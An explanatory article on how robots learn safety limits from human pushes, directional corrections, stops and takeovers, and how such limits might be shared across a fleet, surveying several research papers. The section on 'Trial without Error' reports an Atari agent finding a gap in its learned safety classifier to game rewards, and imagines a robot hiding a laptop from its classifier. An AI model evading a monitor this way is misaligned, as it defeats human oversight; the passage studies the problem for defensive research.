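# Teaching Robots Their Limits Through Human Corrections, and Sharing Those Limits Between Robots

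## Limits, corrections and shared norms: the basic ideas

In robotics, learning from human corrections means that a robot changes its later behaviour because a person nearby has pushed it, stopped it, steered it or told it what it did wrong. Much of the research uses these corrections to make robots better at their tasks, and a smaller body of work uses them to teach robots limits. A limit, or constraint, rules out some actions or situations however much they would help with the task.

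### Tea over a laptop

A home robot is carrying a mug of hot tea to a desk, and the shortest path for its arm runs over an open laptop. The user pushes the arm aside, and the robot takes a longer path. The robot uploads a record of the push. Some weeks later, its maker sends an update to 10,000 other robots, which from then on keep hot drinks away from laptops.

Pushes like this one are common in laboratory experiments. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of household tasks, in one of which a robot arm moved a cup over a laptop and ten volunteers had to push it clear. The update to 10,000 homes is hypothetical. Four steps must succeed between the push and the update reaching the last home, and each can fail independently.

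1. The robot reads the signal. Many arms don't. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact, the arm gives way like a spring and then goes back to its planned path. Losey and colleagues compared this with an arm that took the push as evidence that the plan was wrong and replanned the rest of the motion. Volunteers spent less force and less time on the learning arm. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the springy one.
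2. The robot learns a limit. One push concerns one path on one afternoon, and the limit has to cover paths that nobody has pushed yet.
3. The maker combines feedback from several people into one result, a step called aggregation. Another user may have pushed the same model of arm towards a laptop, because a child was sitting on the other side.
4. The maker copies the result to the fleet, meaning a group of robots that share data, a store of rules or the software that picks their actions.

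### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state is a description of the situation at one instant. In Losey and colleagues' work, it consists of the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. For the tea task, it would also need to include the positions of the mug and the laptop, and how full the mug is. An action is the robot's next command, here the turning force at each joint. A person who pushes the arm adds their own force, so both forces affect the motion that follows. A policy is the rule or trained network that maps what the robot observes to what it does. A reward is a number that scores behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In the tea task, the robot might get 20 points for delivering the tea and lose one for every second it takes.

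The states and actions of one delivery, strung together, make a trajectory, written ξ. With a limit in place, the robot's problem is:

maximise over π: E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

subject to: g(ξ) ≤ 0

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at each time step, r is the reward, and E is the average over whatever chance puts in the way. The limit is g. It takes a whole trajectory and returns a number, which is zero or less if the trajectory is acceptable and more than zero if it isn't. Suppose the user wants 30 cm between the mug and the laptop. Then g(ξ) = 30 − d(ξ), where d is the smallest horizontal distance in centimetres during the delivery. Passing at 45 cm gives −15, which is fine. Passing at 10 cm gives 20, and no amount of reward makes that trajectory admissible. (Where the motion itself is uncertain, the condition has to hold for every trajectory the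 policy can produce, or with some stated probability.)

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in nearly this form, but with a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. The robot is given the task cost but not g. It starts with a family of candidates for g, each a weighted sum of chosen features, and human corrections narrow down the weights. Such a family is called the hypothesis space, the set of possible limits from which the learning method can choose. If every limit in it depends only on distance from the laptop, pushes cannot teach the robot that an empty mug is harmless.

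### Why a penalty is not a limit

Engineers often leave out g and subtract points instead. Suppose crossing the laptop loses 10 points and each second of delay loses 1. The detour takes four seconds longer, so it loses only 4 points and the robot goes round. If someone then raises the penalty for delay to 3 points a second because the user likes tea hot, the detour loses 12 points, and the robot carries the tea over the laptop even though nothing has malfunctioned.

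The obvious reply is to use a bigger penalty, and if rewards are bounded this does work. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a small example in which every step costs 1, an unsafe state lies one step from the start and the goal lies two steps away. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than any other step, the best policy walks straight into it, because that ends the episode sooner. Any penalty above 2 sends the agent to the goal. For the general case they derive a threshold for the reward at unsafe states:

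min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy certain to finish could take. C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. If the reward is below the threshold, the best policy minimizes the chance of entering an unsafe state. If the reward is above the threshold, this is not guaranteed.

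A penalty can therefore enforce a limit, but the right size depends on the task and the building. A bigger house raises D and a more valuable errand raises R_max, and either one raises the penalty needed. So a penalty tuned in one flat may be too small in some of the other 10,000 homes.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) adds a case where no fixed penalty gives the right answer. The problem is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, where sin x is exactly at the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c · sin x. The minimum is then at π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for any c above 1, which stays below the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No value of c gives arcsin ε. A tea robot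 with this kind of trade-off would either ignore the laptop or stay much too far from it, and would never settle at 30 cm. Methods that adjust c during training can find the solution at the limit, by raising c while the robot breaks the limit and lowering it when there is slack.

The argument from Ramirez and colleagues that matters most for sharing limits is about accountability. Anyone can check "at least 30 cm" with a ruler, and relaxing it to 20 cm is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient from 10 to 7 relaxes the same requirement but looks like routine tuning. Still, they think a penalty is often the better tool for a soft preference, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit met on training data may fail on new data.

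### What people signal, and what they leave open

A correction is a signal in which a person tells or shows the robot, while it is carrying out a task, how its behaviour should change. An intervention is a correction that interrupts the robot. It can be a stop, which only halts the robot, or a takeover, in which the person controls it for a while. Approval is a positive or negative judgement of what the robot is doing or proposes to do.

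| Signal | With the tea | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push | The user shoves the arm sideways | Whether the trouble was the laptop, the height, the speed or the tilt of the mug |
| Direction | The user presses "left" | How far left |
| Stop | The user hits the red button | What to do instead, and which moment was the bad one |
| Takeover | The user steers the arm round the laptop | Whether other routes would have done as well |
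| Approval | Thumbs down, or thumbs up | Which part of the motion earned it; a thumbs up also gives no hint of where the edge is |
| Spoken correction | "Not over the computer" | What counts as "over", and whether the rule covers phones or cold water |

A person who pushes a robot to correct it can also change something by accident. Losey and colleagues describe someone who presses the robot's arm down to bring a cup closer to the table and accidentally tilts the cup. A robot that learns from the whole push also learns something about tilt that the person didn't mean to teach it.

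A more basic difference between a correction and a limit is that a correction only compares two behaviours. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to a stretch of behaviour that makes it better. A correction can therefore show that the path round the laptop is better than the path over it, but not whether the path over it was forbidden or merely worse. Most earlier researchers used corrections to learn a reward, for which a ranking was enough. Xie and colleagues describe their method as the first to learn safety constraints from human feedback.

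The method also assumes that a person corrects the robot while it is still inside the acceptable region, because correcting a car after a crash is pointless, and triggers the emergency stop once the robot has left that region. Everything before the stop therefore counts as acceptable. Real users won't always act this way, because some are slow and some are nervous.

The user can also correct the robot without touching its arm, by sliding the laptop out of the way. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats such rearrangements as corrections too, and notes that the earlier methods it builds on all assumed the person would move the robot. People also shield objects from a robot's camera or turn the robot to face the wall. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy around household robots, groups these two cues with spoken rebukes such as "That's private".

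Silence is the hardest response to interpret. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning tasks and asked how they would help. Participants proposed giving feedback, advice, demonstrations and information, but some chose to hold back, either to let the robot become independent or to see whether it had learned. If a robot passes the laptop and hears nothing, the user may be satisfied, testing the robot, or in another room.

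### Why people teach limits on the spot

A robot's maker can't easily write down every limit before shipping. Some limits hold across tasks and could be written in advance, such as that a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* gives this example, but calls writing even these limits by hand slow and error-prone. Other limits depend on the situation. Xie and colleagues describe a robot waiter carrying a tray, where avoiding spills depends on speed, how the food's weight is spread and the surroundings. Diners also differ in how close they want the robot, since some are comfortable with it a foot or two away and others want it further off.

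The right limit depends on the situation as much as on the person. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, build their method around cases like the tea, where a cup's distance from a laptop matters when the cup is full but hardly matters when it is empty. They also asked 12 people how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person. Six gave the same general answer, that sharper utensils should stay further away. The other six gave five different versions. Some of these had a boundary past which distance stopped mattering, and one participant wanted a zone around the person that "no utensil should cross". The sample is tiny, but a single factory setting would have been wrong for several of these participants.

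In *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), engineers fix the limits on collisions and reach before the robot arrives. These usually leave many acceptable plans, and the robot then learns personal limits that narrow the choice further. In the paper's assisted-feeding system, one such limit is how much the arm may block the user's view during a meal. Since learned limits only add to the engineers' list, a wrong one can make the robot reject acceptable plans or become useless, but it can't switch off collision avoidance. This protection still depends on what the engineers' list covers, and it may not cover laptops.

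### Preference, safety limit or norm

Losey and colleagues give two reasons a person might push a robot arm that is carrying coffee. The robot may be doing the task wrongly, such as holding the cup at an angle that will spill the coffee, or doing it in a way this person dislikes, such as carrying the cup too high. The force on the joints could be the same in both cases. The correction in the tea example has at least three possible meanings. The user may like drinks to come from the left, which is a preference that belongs in the reward and can be outweighed by a good enough reason. The user may want no hot liquid above that laptop, ever, which is a safety limit. Or the user may believe that nobody should carry hot liquid over other people's computers, which is a norm, a limit that people apply to a group and not only to the one they corrected.

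User preferences and safety are not always separate matters for a robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a user's preference also affects how much force a humanoid applies, so a robot that learns the preference wrongly can hurt someone.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) set a stricter test for norms in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. An instruction to do or not do something in a given context is a norm if enough people in the community follow it and also demand that others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference. The demand varies in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Norms also depend closely on place. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of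 the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene.

Corrections are poor evidence of whether other people would demand the same thing. A push shows only what one person wanted in one room. Watching people doesn't help much either, because those who comply with a prohibition leave nothing to observe and are seldom praised for it. The maker's update makes it even harder to tell whether a norm is shared. Overnight, 10,000 robots start following the laptop rule, which looks to an observer like the first half of Malle's test, though perhaps only one person ever asked for the rule.

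Whether the rule should be shared with other robots depends on its scope, meaning the people, places, tasks and robot bodies it is meant to cover. A shared limit is a mistaken norm if it is too strict, too lax, or correct but applied outside its scope. "No drinks above any table" would be too strict. "No tea above laptops" may be too lax if the robot then carries soup over one. A clearance of 30 cm could be exactly right in the study where the user pushed the arm, but stop a robot in a café with narrow tables from putting down a cup.

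## Inferring a limit from pushes and directional corrections

When someone pushes a robot arm, its sensors measure the force but not the reason for it. To infer a rule about laptops from that force, the robot needs a model of why people push. Most work since 2017 assumes that a push improves the path by the person's own standards, and uses the push to adjust a reward. Xie and colleagues also assume that the robot was still inside the person's limit when the correction came. With that extra assumption, the robot can estimate roughly where the limit lies from a handful of corrections.

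### Bending the path and shifting the weights

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method behind the cup-and-laptop experiment. Engineers give the robot a fixed list of features, each measuring one aspect of a path, such as its length or its distance from the laptop. The robot scores a path ξ as θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) holds the feature values summed along the path and θ holds the features' weights, which the robot learns. The robot follows the highest-scoring path.

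A push sets off three steps.

1. The robot estimates the path that the person wanted. It bends its planned path like a rubber band pulled at one point, so that the two ends stay put, the pushed point moves furthest and its neighbours follow. In symbols, ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U, where ξ_R is the robot's path, ξ_H is the bent one, U is the push, A spreads it along the path and μ sets how far the path bends.
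2. The robot compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α [ Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) ]

3. The robot replans with the new weights.

The engineers choose the step size α, which is constant. If the bent path stays further from the laptop than the planned one did, the weight on distance from the laptop increases in proportion to the difference.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tea robot scores a route as its shortness plus w times its clearance from the laptop. Both features range from 0 to 1, and w starts at 0. The direct route has shortness 1.0 and clearance 0.2, and a detour has shortness 0.7 and clearance 0.9, so the detour scores higher once w is above 0.43. With α = 1, a push that bends the direct route out to a clearance of 0.6 raises w to 0.4, just below that threshold. A second push like it raises w to 0.8, and the robot then takes the detour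 without being pushed.

Now someone moves the desk, and the only detour left is long, with a shortness of 0.1. The detour scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the direct route scores 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.16, so the robot carries the tea over the laptop again. Both pushes changed only how much clearance counts relative to shortness, so the robot learned a trade-off rather than a limit.

This method works well for learning trade-offs. A push changes the weights and not just one path, so a robot pushed away from one obstacle also stays farther from the next one. In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the learning robot with one that bent its path but learned nothing. The learning robot avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated user. In the 2017 user study, people also rated the learning arm a better collaborator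 than the springy one, but no more predictable. One participant told Bajcsy and colleagues that with a hard enough push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode".

To stop the robot from learning from accidental changes, Losey and colleagues let each push change only one weight, the one whose feature the push altered most. They tested this on a simulated user who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. When all the weights updated together, the robot also learned to come close to the person, and the user had to undo this. The user made corrections at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when only one weight changed at a time. For a user who corrected perfectly, the two versions did equally well.

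### Reading several pushes together

The 2017 update treats each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. The person wants to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm towards the right spot deforms the bag a little, and pushing the other arm then restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the bag's shape doesn't matter, even though the person was about to restore it with the next push.

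Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence. For each candidate θ, they add up the rewards of all the intermediate paths, giving older ones less weight, and subtract the effort of pushing. The result is D(θ). They also compute D*(θ), the best total that any sequence with the same number of pushes could have reached if θ were what the person wanted. The likelihood of the observed pushes is then roughly exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)), so it is high when the person's pushes were close to the best possible under θ. Finding D* means searching over both when and how to push, so the robot computes it in advance for a stored set of candidates.

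Nine people corrected two real arms carrying a bag, five times each, and the robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push separately, which was no better than guessing (33%). However, the bag task was designed to bring out this difference. In a simulated navigation task with 15 participants, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, and much less informative only when there were two.

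A tea robot could have the same problem if a user shoves the arm sideways, which tilts the mug, and then straightens the mug. Li and colleagues' method would help with that. But it still outputs a set of weights, so the robot could carry the tea over the laptop if the detour around it were long enough.

### Two cuts for every correction

Xie and colleagues' method, safe MPC alignment, learns the limit g itself. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which the robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again from where it finds itself. The engineers supply the task cost J and a family of possible limits:

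g_θ(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_rφ_r(ξ) ≤ 0

The φs are features of the planned path ξ, and the r weights in θ are unknown. The weight on φ₀ is fixed at 1 because doubling every term would not change the limit. Each choice of θ defines one candidate limit. At the start, the candidates fill a box that has a lowest and a highest value for each weight.

The robot plans by minimising

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ))

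The second term is a barrier that grows without bound as the plan approaches the edge of the current candidate limit, so the plan cannot cross the edge, however much doing so would reduce the task cost. A fixed penalty would not guarantee this. The constant γ sets how far from the edge the barrier starts to matter.

The method then assumes that a correction points, on average, in a direction that lowers B as the person would compute it, with the true weights. Near the edge the barrier dominates B, so a correction there should mostly make the plan safer. Far from the edge, it may serve the task instead. Only the direction counts. Exactly half of all directions lower B, so the person can aim roughly, and pushing harder makes no difference. (In the 2017 update, a harder push bends the path further and shifts the weights more, which can overshoot.)

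Each correction removes candidates in two ways.

- The direction cut removes every θ under which the correction would have made B worse.
- The acceptance cut removes every θ under which the robot's plan was already over the limit, which the method assumes it wasn't.

Both conditions can be rearranged to be linear in θ, so each restricts θ to a half-space. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight line if there are two weights, or of a flat surface if there are more.

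The tea robot again serves as an example, with invented numbers. The candidates have the form θ₁ · closeness + θ₂ · speed − 1 ≤ 0, where closeness rises from 0 to 1 as the mug approaches the laptop. The user presses "left" when the plan has closeness 0.5 and speed 0.4, so the acceptance cut keeps the weights with 0.5θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ < 1. Suppose that moving left raises the task cost at a rate of 2, lowers closeness at a rate of 0.5 and does not change speed, and that γ = 1. The direction cut then keeps the weights with 1.5θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ ≥ 2.

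If speed plays no part, θ₂ is 0 and θ₁ must lie between 1.33 and 2, which puts the edge at a closeness between 0.5 and 0.75. The lower figure comes from the acceptance cut, since the robot was at 0.5 and still inside the limit. The upper figure comes from the direction cut, since a user with a looser limit would not have moved the robot away at that much task cost. The correction also rules out limits on speed alone, because moving left did not change the speed. Limits that combine closeness and speed are still possible, and narrowing them down would require further corrections at other speeds.

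The figure of 0.75 depends on γ, which can't be looked up for a real person. With γ at 2, the same key press would leave edges up to 1.0. Xie and colleagues varied γ from 0.01 to 10 and found that the number of corrections hardly changed, but their simulated user computed corrections from the same B as the robot.

### Where to guess next, and how many corrections that takes

After each pair of cuts, the robot needs a new guess for θ to plan with. The direction cut always passes exactly through the current guess, because the plan was already the best one for that guess and a small change in any direction neither helps nor hurts. A cut through the middle of the remaining candidates removes a substantial share of them whatever its direction, while a cut through a guess near the border may remove very few.

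The exact centre of mass is very hard to compute when there are many weights, so Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. A standard optimiser finds this quickly. A known theorem guarantees that each cut removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights, so at least half is removed with two weights and a fifth with five.

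This gives an upper limit on the number of corrections. Suppose the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of radius ρ, and the starting box contains that ball. As long as the corrections obey the assumptions, no cut ever touches the ball, so the remaining volume can't shrink below the ball's volume. The robot must therefore reach an acceptable θ in fewer than K corrections, where

K = ⌈ ln( τ_r ρ^r / V₀ ) / ln( 1 − 1/r ) ⌉

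V₀ is the volume of the starting box, τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With two weights, a box of 10 by 10 and ρ = 0.5, the ball is a disc with area π × 0.25 = 0.785, and the box has area 100. The logarithm of 0.00785 is −4.85, the logarithm of ½ is −0.69, and their ratio is 6.99, so K is 7. With five weights and the same side length and radius, the ball has volume 0.164 and the box 100,000. The logarithms are −13.32 and −0.223, so K is 60. K rises because the ball is a much smaller part of the box and each cut is guaranteed to remove a smaller fraction of the box.

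Actual learning can be much faster than the bound. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the formula gives a bound of 16 corrections (the paper's figure of 17.28 omits the factor π), and the robot needed 11.8 on average over 50 runs. For a two-jointed arm with five weights, the formula gives 69 and the robot needed 25 to 30. Human participants also corrected a simulated drone with 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Even if every θ in the largest ball that fits in that box were acceptable, K would be 342, but successful participants needed only about 16 corrections. So with many features, the bound shows that the process must end but doesn't closely predict when. People succeed sooner because they stop once the robot behaves well on the tasks in front of them, which may require learning only part of the limit.

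When the robot picked its next guess at random from the remaining candidates, it needed 11.9 corrections on average in the pendulum task, practically the same as with the ellipsoid, although the number varied more between runs. Using cuts made a far larger difference, since a comparison method that treated the size and direction of each correction as an exact gradient needed 240 corrections on average. Xie and colleagues adapted that method from earlier work on physical corrections because they found little research on learning limits from human feedback to compare with.

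### When no candidate fits

If the starting box doesn't contain the right θ, each cut still removes at least 1/r of what is left. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining region then shrinks to nothing against the wall of the box, because the cuts keep moving the guess towards an answer outside it. The robot therefore checks its guess after K − 1 corrections. If any weight is within a small distance of its lowest or highest permitted value, the robot reports that its hypothesis space probably doesn't contain the person's limit. In the pendulum task, one true weight was 1, but the researchers capped that weight at 0.8. The program stopped after seven corrections with its guess near the wall.

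A robot that can report that none of its candidates fits is much safer to learn from than one that always returns its best guess. But the proof covers only the case where the right weights exist but lie outside the box, which a bigger box would fix. If the robot lacks a feature, there may be no right weights at all. Suppose the user corrects the tea robot when the mug is full and lets it pass when the mug is empty, but no feature describes how full the mug is. The cuts from different deliveries may then contradict each other and leave no candidates, or the guess may settle inside the box on a distance that is wrong for both mugs. The theorem does not guarantee that the check would detect the problem.

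The check also can't be made until after K − 1 corrections, which would be several hundred in a problem the size of the drone task. People are unlikely to correct a household robot that many times only to find out that their effort was wasted.

### The drone, the slot and the watering pot

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 15 students at Arizona State University. In one simulated game, the participant used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate whose position the robot hadn't been given. In another, a simulated Franka arm (a common research robot) had to pass its gripper through a narrow slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. The same students then taught a real Franka arm to pour from a watering pot into a sink while moving past it. They corrected the arm by taking hold of it and shifting it, at most 15 times per trial.

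| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone through a gate (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm through a slot (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring on the move (real arm) | 5 | 84.0% | 6.88 |

These are good results for beginners, and a real user might put up with seven corrections. To succeed, the drone had to pass the gate six times in a row without a collision, which does test a limit. In the pouring task, however, the participant first had to be satisfied with the robot's motion while the nozzle was sealed. The researchers then opened the nozzle and counted the trial as a success if more than 50 grams of water landed in the sink, so a robot could succeed and still spill some on the floor.

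Despite its success rate, the drone learned a limit that matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept rising towards the top edge, and people corrected it there. Xie and colleagues point out that the same drone would fail if someone placed a target below the gate. Corrections teach a limit only where the robot reaches it, which depends on the robot's tasks. A tea robot whose kitchen is always to the left of the desk may learn the limit on only one side of the laptop.

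### Late, nervous and mistaken corrections

If either cut removes the right θ, no later correction can bring it back, so the method depends on people behaving as it assumes.

The acceptance cut requires the correction to arrive before the robot crosses the limit. If the correction is late, the learned limit will be too lax. Suppose the user wants 30 cm of clearance and reacts when the mug reaches that distance. If the arm is moving at 20 cm a second and the push takes half a second, the mug is 20 cm away by the time the robot is corrected. The robot then discards every candidate limit that forbids 20 cm, including the right one. People often wait to intervene. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes them as stepping in when a robot is failing or about to fail, and a correction made once the robot is already failing comes too late.

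A nervous correction has the opposite effect. In the closeness example, a user whose real limit is 0.9 might flinch and press "left" at 0.5. The direction cut then removes everything above 0.75, and the robot learns a limit stricter than the user's own.

The simulations don't show how much this matters, because the simulated user never corrected after crossing the limit and always chose a direction that lowered B. Xie and colleagues varied how far from the edge the corrections could come, and their method found the right weights every time, while a comparison method failed when corrections came early. In the human studies, which are more informative here, most failures came from corrections in the wrong direction. In one drone trial, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and could not undo the effect afterwards.

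The paper suggests allowing some slack in the direction cut and filtering out suspicious corrections before cutting. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, develops the idea for a different signal, people's rankings of pairs of trajectories. The robot groups the rankings into batches, uses a vote within each batch to decide where to cut, and cuts conservatively so that a few false rankings can't rule out too many candidate rewards. The method did about as well as existing ones when all the rankings were right and much better when many were wrong. However, it learns a reward, and adapting it to limits would mean waiting for a batch of corrections before acting on any of them, which is awkward when the robot is already moving the mug toward the laptop.

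The features are the other weak point. Xie and colleagues recommend starting with a few and adding more until the user is satisfied. For the drone and the Franka arm, they used smooth bumps spread over positions and angles, which can approximate limits of many shapes. In the pouring task, they couldn't easily describe the water, so they put the limit on the arm's pose, which works as long as the pot is equally full each time. Using more features makes it more likely that the right limit is among the candidates, but it also raises K steeply and leaves more combinations that fit the same few corrections. Bajcsy and colleagues' method also takes its features as given, though a robot can estimate how well any weighting of them explains a push and learn less when none does.

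### Limits from safe demonstrations

A larger body of research infers limits from complete demonstrations. If a competent person takes a detour, something probably ruled out the shorter path, and the bends in the detour show where the obstacle is. Two recent papers address problems that also affect learning from corrections.

In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the robot chooses which demonstrations to ask for. It keeps a probability distribution over possible limits and looks for a point on the likely boundary where it is most uncertain. Then it picks a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should graze that point. For a simulated quadcopter, the learned limit classified 99.2% of test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the robot chose starts and goals at random. An optimiser produced the demonstrations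 in the simulations, so the results don't show how well this works with people. The idea would carry over to corrections. A drone that had learned only the top edge of the gate could look for the bottom edge by proposing a flight to a low target and letting its owner correct it.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), the second paper, addresses the shortage of unsafe examples. Safe demonstrations show only what is permitted, and collecting violations on purpose is dangerous, so the robot generates possible violations itself. It learns from the demonstrations how its actions change the world, then varies the demonstrator's actions slightly and predicts the results. If a variation would have earned more reward than the demonstration, the robot treats it as forbidden, since an ideal demonstrator would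 otherwise have chosen it.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas learned this way overlapped with the true ones by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method, which also had access to recordings that might contain violations. In five harder simulated robot tasks, there were 35% to 97% fewer violations than with that method, but a simulated four-legged robot still broke its limit on about 15 of every 1,000 time steps.

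Inferring a limit from a detour depends on how well the demonstrator chooses their path. Zhang and colleagues prove that the inference holds when the demonstrator is optimal, the reward is known and the model of the robot's motion is exact. Otherwise, they treat it as a rule of thumb. Someone who carries tea the long way round out of habit, or to keep away from a draughty window, would teach the robot a limit they didn't intend. Xie and colleagues' corrections have an advantage here because the person reacts to something the robot is about to do. They also take less skill, because pressing "left" is easier than steering an arm with seven joints along an optimal path.

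## Learning from stops, takeovers and approval

Almost anyone can use a stop button or a thumbs down without training, but neither shows the robot which way to move, as pressing "left" does. The robot has to learn from when the person pressed the button and from all the times they didn't.

### A person blocks, then a classifier takes over

An early experiment turned a person's decisions to block an agent's actions into a limit that software could enforce alone. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used software agents that were learning three Atari games from scratch, and defined one catastrophe in each game. The catastrophes were the paddle entering a strip at the bottom of the screen in Pong, the player shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and the bird losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

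For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. When the agent proposed an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on which actions the person had blocked or allowed. The Blocker replaced the person for the rest of the agent's training. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, they set the Blocker to err towards blocking.

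Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by struggling with the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because that position looked so different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training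 labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

An agent that gains from breaking a limit will, in effect, search for gaps in it. For example, a tea robot rewarded for speed could find a camera angle from which its classifier doesn't recognise a laptop.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a large penalty could replace the Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty bigger than any score the agent could earn, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agent still caused them. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided the strip, it stopped seeing examples of what happens there, and further training overwrote its earlier learning. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only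 when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. So a penalty that is large enough in theory may still fail to prevent catastrophes in a network that keeps learning, which is a good reason to keep the limit in a separate program.

A blocker that is a separate program can also be transferred to other agents. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to agents of other designs, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden strip. This is encouraging for sharing limits between robots, although the strip is a very simple limit and all the agents were playing the same game.

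The main obstacle is human time. The time needed is the seconds per label multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts the classifier needs to see. For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the strip, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Learning from a robot that already behaves well therefore takes much more human time, because its owner rarely has a reason to stop it. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it can fall from, and the researchers estimated that this would take at least a year of watching. Two of the researchers had served as the overseers, so even the Pong figure comes from people who knew exactly what to look for.

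The three catastrophes also had to be avoidable by a single action at the last moment. A heavy arm swinging a mug towards a laptop may need more time than that. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea by having the agent imagine several steps ahead, using a learned model of its surroundings. A classifier trained on human judgements checks each imagined step, and if one looks dangerous, a planner takes over early. In simulated tasks, this method caused fewer catastrophes than those it was compared with, including a version of the original Blocker, but it needs a model that predicts the next few steps well.

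### What a takeover teaches, and what copying it leaves out

A takeover shows the robot what to do instead. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses takeovers to teach a policy to drive. It builds on DAgger, an older method in which a novice policy drives while an expert supplies the right action at every moment. In DAgger, control passes between the two at random, and people steer badly when the wheel obeys them only some of the time. In HG-DAgger (short for "human-gated DAgger"), the person takes over when the car gets into trouble, keeps full control until the car is safe again and then hands control back. The novice first learns from ordinary demonstrations, then adds only the person's actions during takeovers to its training data.

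Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times, while the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once. They caution that they had too little driving data for statistical significance.

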